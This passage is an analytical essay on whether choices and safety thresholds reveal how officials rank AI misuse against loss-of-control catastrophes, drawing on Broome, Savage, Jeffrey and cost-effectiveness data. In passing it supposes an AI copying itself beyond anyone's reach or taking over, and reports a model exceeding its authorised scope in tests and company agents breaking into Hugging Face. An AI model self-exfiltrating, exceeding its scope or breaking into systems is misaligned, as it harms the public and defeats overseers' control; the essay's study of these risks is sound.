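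Another approach lets people postpone a choice. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) describes a model that allows gaps in a person's ranking. The person chooses an option if it is better than the rest and otherwise defers. In a group of participants whose behaviour fell short of standard rationality, this model explained most people's behaviour better than a complete order did. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) applies Eliaz and Ok's method to people whose choices vary randomly between occasions.

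Governments postpone choices too, often by commissioning a review. But they also delay when they lack money or face an election, so a delay is weak evidence that they can't rank two risks.

### Pairs that nobody can choose between

Even a perfect record of choices would lack some comparisons, a problem John Broome raises in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). A Humean, in his sense, holds that no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Broome argues that this moderate position is unstable because its consistency rules exclude no pattern of choices.

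His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. This looks like a cycle. Maurice replies that staying at home isn't the same option both times, because it would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore has four options, which he can put in a consistent order:

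1. staying at home instead of visiting Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home instead of mountaineering

Anyone could use this defence. Transitivity requires someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z, so it only constrains choices between pairs that share an option. If the description of every option includes what the chooser turned down for it, no option appears in two different pairs, and any pattern of choices between pairs satisfies transitivity.

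Transitivity constrains Maurice's preferences only if we can say that he should be indifferent between staying home instead of visiting Rome and staying home instead of mountaineering, unless the difference justifies a preference. Nobody can offer him a choice between those two, because which one he gets depends on what else was available. A Humean can't impose this requirement anyway, because it means calling a single preference irrational on its own.

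The philosopher James Dreier proposed that Maurice should imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative to home was Rome. If he prefers staying at home, his point about cowardice explains his choices. This is a sensible way to question Maurice, but it relies on a preference that his behaviour could never show.

### Whether two catastrophes form such a pair

Officials choose policies that make M (a million deaths from misuse) and L (100 million deaths from loss of control) each more or less likely, but nobody has had to choose between the two outcomes themselves.

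This alone doesn't make the pair like Maurice's, because we can describe the choice without contradiction. Suppose a security agency learns that criminals are about to release a pathogen and that an AI system is about to copy itself beyond anyone's reach. If the agency's only team can stop just one of these, the agency must choose which catastrophe to prevent.

Some descriptions of the outcomes make the choice impossible. Many people may feel that the worst part of losing control of AI would be that humanity never agreed to it, so the outcome to compare would be "AI systems take over without humanity's consent". But if humanity chose that outcome over an attack, it would be consenting, and the outcome would no longer fit the description. Accidents raise a milder version of this problem. An official who lets a faulty product go on sale, knowing that it will kill 10,000 people, may not intend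 their deaths, but few people would call the result a plain accident.

One reply is that hypothetical choices are enough to ground comparisons. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts for the sake of argument a definition common in economics books, under which a person prefers A to B if they would choose A over B. He adds that it needs fixing to allow for indifference. Unlike Buridan's donkey, which starves between two equally delicious bales of hay, an indifferent person just takes one, without preferring it. An official who can't rank two catastrophes would also pick one if forced, so the definition must also allow for gaps in a person's ranking.

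The reply works for the security agency, because it is clear what facing that choice would involve. But it loses the main attraction of revealed preference, that an observer didn't have to rely on what people say. The usual evidence for a hypothetical choice is a person's own account of what they would do. Officials asked for such an account will presumably decide which catastrophe is worse before they answer, so the comparison rests on that judgement and the imagined choice only reflects it. Where the choice would change the outcome, as with consent to an AI takeover, it is hard to see what the hypothetical question means.

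Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility has a related weakness. It derives both probabilities and values from a person's preferences, but it requires the person to have preferences between acts that pair any outcome with any state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that leads to drinking lemonade in hot weather even if the weather is cold. To rank AI catastrophes by Savage's method, an official would need preferences about an act that leads to a deliberate attack even in a world without attackers.

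### The identification problem

Even real choices between feasible policies reveal less than they seem to. Suppose a government can fund one of two programmes at the same cost. Misuse defences would cut the chance of a misuse catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. Research on controlling AI systems would cut the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe by between 0.001 and 0.1 points. The government funds the misuse defences.

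Let w be how many times as bad the loss-of-control catastrophe is as the misuse catastrophe, and let r be the cut from control research in percentage points. If the government minimises expected harm, its choice implies that

w × r ≤ 0.5

Loss of control counts at most 5 times as much as misuse if r is 0.1, and at most 500 times as much if r is 0.001. A government that considers loss of control 100 times as bad as misuse would make this choice if it believed r was below 0.005. A government that considers it only twice as bad, or less bad than misuse, would make the same choice at every value in the range.

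The correct limit also depends on how the government decides. A government that follows the unanimity rule prefers the misuse defences only if they do better at every admissible value of r, which requires w to be below 5. If w is between 5 and 500, the rule leaves the two programmes unranked, and the government may have picked one without preferring it.

More choices of this kind can determine w × r but not w itself. Suppose the government would switch to control research if the misuse defences cut misuse risk by less than 0.2 points. Then w × r is 0.2, but w could be 2 and r 0.1, or w could be 200 and r 0.001.

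To separate the two, the observer needs an independent measure of what the government believes. Savage's method lets people stake the same prize on different events. Someone who would rather win $100 if E happens than if F happens must consider E more likely, provided the prize is worth the same in either case. Catastrophes violate this condition, because money may be worth much less afterwards.

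For example, an official might believe that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and expect money to be worth a tenth as much after one. To that official, a bet that pays $100 in a catastrophe is worth about as much as a 0.1% chance of $100 in normal times. An analyst who ignored the change in money's value would infer that the official believes the chance is 0.1%. The same error would make the estimate of r ten times too low, and so the estimate of w ten times too high.

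Savage's theory also works properly only if acts don't affect the probabilities of the states, but safeguards are meant to change those probabilities. Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem by using the probability of each result given the act. However, in his theory the same preferences can usually fit more than one combination of probabilities and values, so the identification problem returns.

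A choice experiment could avoid part of the problem by telling people the probabilities. Participants would choose between imaginary programmes whose effects varied between questions. Suppose someone prefers a programme that cuts the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe by 0.05 points to one that cuts the chance of a misuse catastrophe by 0.5 points, but switches to the misuse programme when the loss-of-control cut falls to 0.02 points. Their w is then between 10 and 25.

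Such an experiment should let people select both programmes or decline to choose, since forcing an answer would record preferences that people don't have. The results would also depend on whether people believed the stated figures. A participant who thinks that control research never works might treat a 0.05-point cut as zero and choose the misuse programme every time. An analyst who assumed the participant believed the figure would conclude that they cared little about losing control of AI.

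### OpenAI's release decisions

Two decisions OpenAI made in September 2026 look like a comparison between misuse and loss of control. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The company released the model with its strongest cyber functions restricted. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

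If OpenAI appears to tolerate a risk of misuse but not a risk of loss of control, the reason may be that it had a better remedy for misuse, not that it considers loss of control more serious. With misuse, it could restrict the functions most useful to attackers and release the rest of the model. A tendency to exceed instructions could appear in almost any task, so there may have been no comparable part to restrict.

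The invented figures below put harm and benefit on one scale, and the company is assumed to release a model only if the benefit is greater than the remaining harm.

| Model | Expected harm without restrictions | Expected harm with the best restrictions | Benefit of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100, from misuse | 5 | 20 | Release with restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 30, from loss of control | 30 | 20 | Shelve |

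A company with these figures considers the unrestricted misuse risk more than three times as serious as the loss-of-control risk, yet it makes the same two decisions as OpenAI.

The benefits of release may have differed too, since OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market when it shelved the later model. The company's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, so releasing a model that exceeded its authorised scope could have brought legal and commercial trouble as well as harm to the public. The failure also may not count as loss of control, because if staff could still stop and correct the model, any harm it caused would be closer to an accident.

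OpenAI's choice would be more informative if one model had both problems and the company had time to fix only one before release. Even then, an observer would need to know how much OpenAI expected each fix to reduce the risk.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Companies and legislatures also set thresholds for several kinds of harm at once. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If 1,000 casualties correspond to $100 billion, each corresponds to $100 million. The reporting threshold in California's SB 53 is 50 casualties or $1 billion, which implies $20 million per casualty. The top level of the Delphi study's rubric implied $100,000 per death.

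These are exchange rates only if the people who set the thresholds meant the harms on either side of the "or" to be equally serious. A legislature might have chosen its figures to keep the number of reports manageable. If large financial losses are more common than mass casualties, it could set a high financial threshold to limit reports. A threshold also doesn't rank harms that are well above it. The California rule requires a report for either sixty deaths or $50 billion of damage, but it doesn't determine which is worse.

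The capability levels in OpenAI's framework are even harder to turn into exchange rates. The framework uses the labels "High" and "Critical" for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. These describe what a model can do and determine which safeguards it needs, but they don't measure the probability of harm. A model that is "Critical" for cybersecurity could be less dangerous than one that is "High" for biology if attackers are less likely to use it or defenders can respond more easily.

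Limits on probability come closer to providing an exchange rate. The regulator in an earlier example tolerated a 1% chance of a million deaths from misuse and a 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths from loss of control. If risks at the two limits are equally serious, the second outcome is 10 times as bad as the first, although it involves 100 times as many deaths. But the regulator might have chosen 0.1% because no available safeguard could guarantee a lower figure. Its priorities would be easier to see if it couldn't afford to meet both limits and had to relax one, though an observer would still need to know how much money relaxing each limit would save.

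### One chooser or many

Public spending on ordinary safety measures shows how large the apparent differences in value can be. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 US measures that reduce the chance of early death, and revised the estimates where possible to make the cost per year of life saved more comparable. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

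| Kind of measure | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxins | $2.8 million |
| All measures | $42,000 |

Suppose a single agent knew these figures, paid for the median toxin measure and turned down the median medical one. Its choice would imply that a life-year lost to toxins matters at least 147 times as much as one lost for want of medical care. People often object more to dangers that others impose on them, which might justify some difference, but a factor of 147 is hard to defend. The difficulty of comparing unlike harms can't explain much of the gap, because both harms are counted in years of life.

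The likelier explanation is that no single agent made these decisions. Hospitals, road-safety officials and environmental regulators have separate budgets and work under different laws. Tengs and colleagues also collected analyses, which may cover measures that nobody adopted. The figures are therefore better evidence of missed opportunities than of anyone's values. Moving $2.8 million from the median toxin measure to the median medical one would save about 147 life-years instead of one, if the cost per life-year stayed the same.

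The priorities of separate bodies can even form a cycle when no single body's priorities do. Suppose a security ministry divides its money between misuse and accidents, and puts misuse first. A technology regulator, which deals with accidents and loss of control, puts accidents first. A research council that funds work on loss of control and misuse puts loss of control first. Together, they rank misuse above accidents, accidents above loss of control, and loss of control above misuse.

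None of the three has been inconsistent, since each has compared only two risks. Properties α and β apply to the choices of one agent with one set of aims, and pooling the choices of three bodies doesn't create such an agent. Even within one company, such as OpenAI, different teams may decide on cyber restrictions and on alignment failures.

A treasury that sets all three budgets is closer to a single chooser, although its decisions may also reflect bargaining between ministers. If it noticed the cycle, it could ask each body how much harm it expected its spending to prevent. Different estimates might explain the cycle, and better evidence could then remove it. If the bodies agreed on the estimates but still put different risks first, they would disagree about values, and the treasury could not settle that by studying more of their choices.
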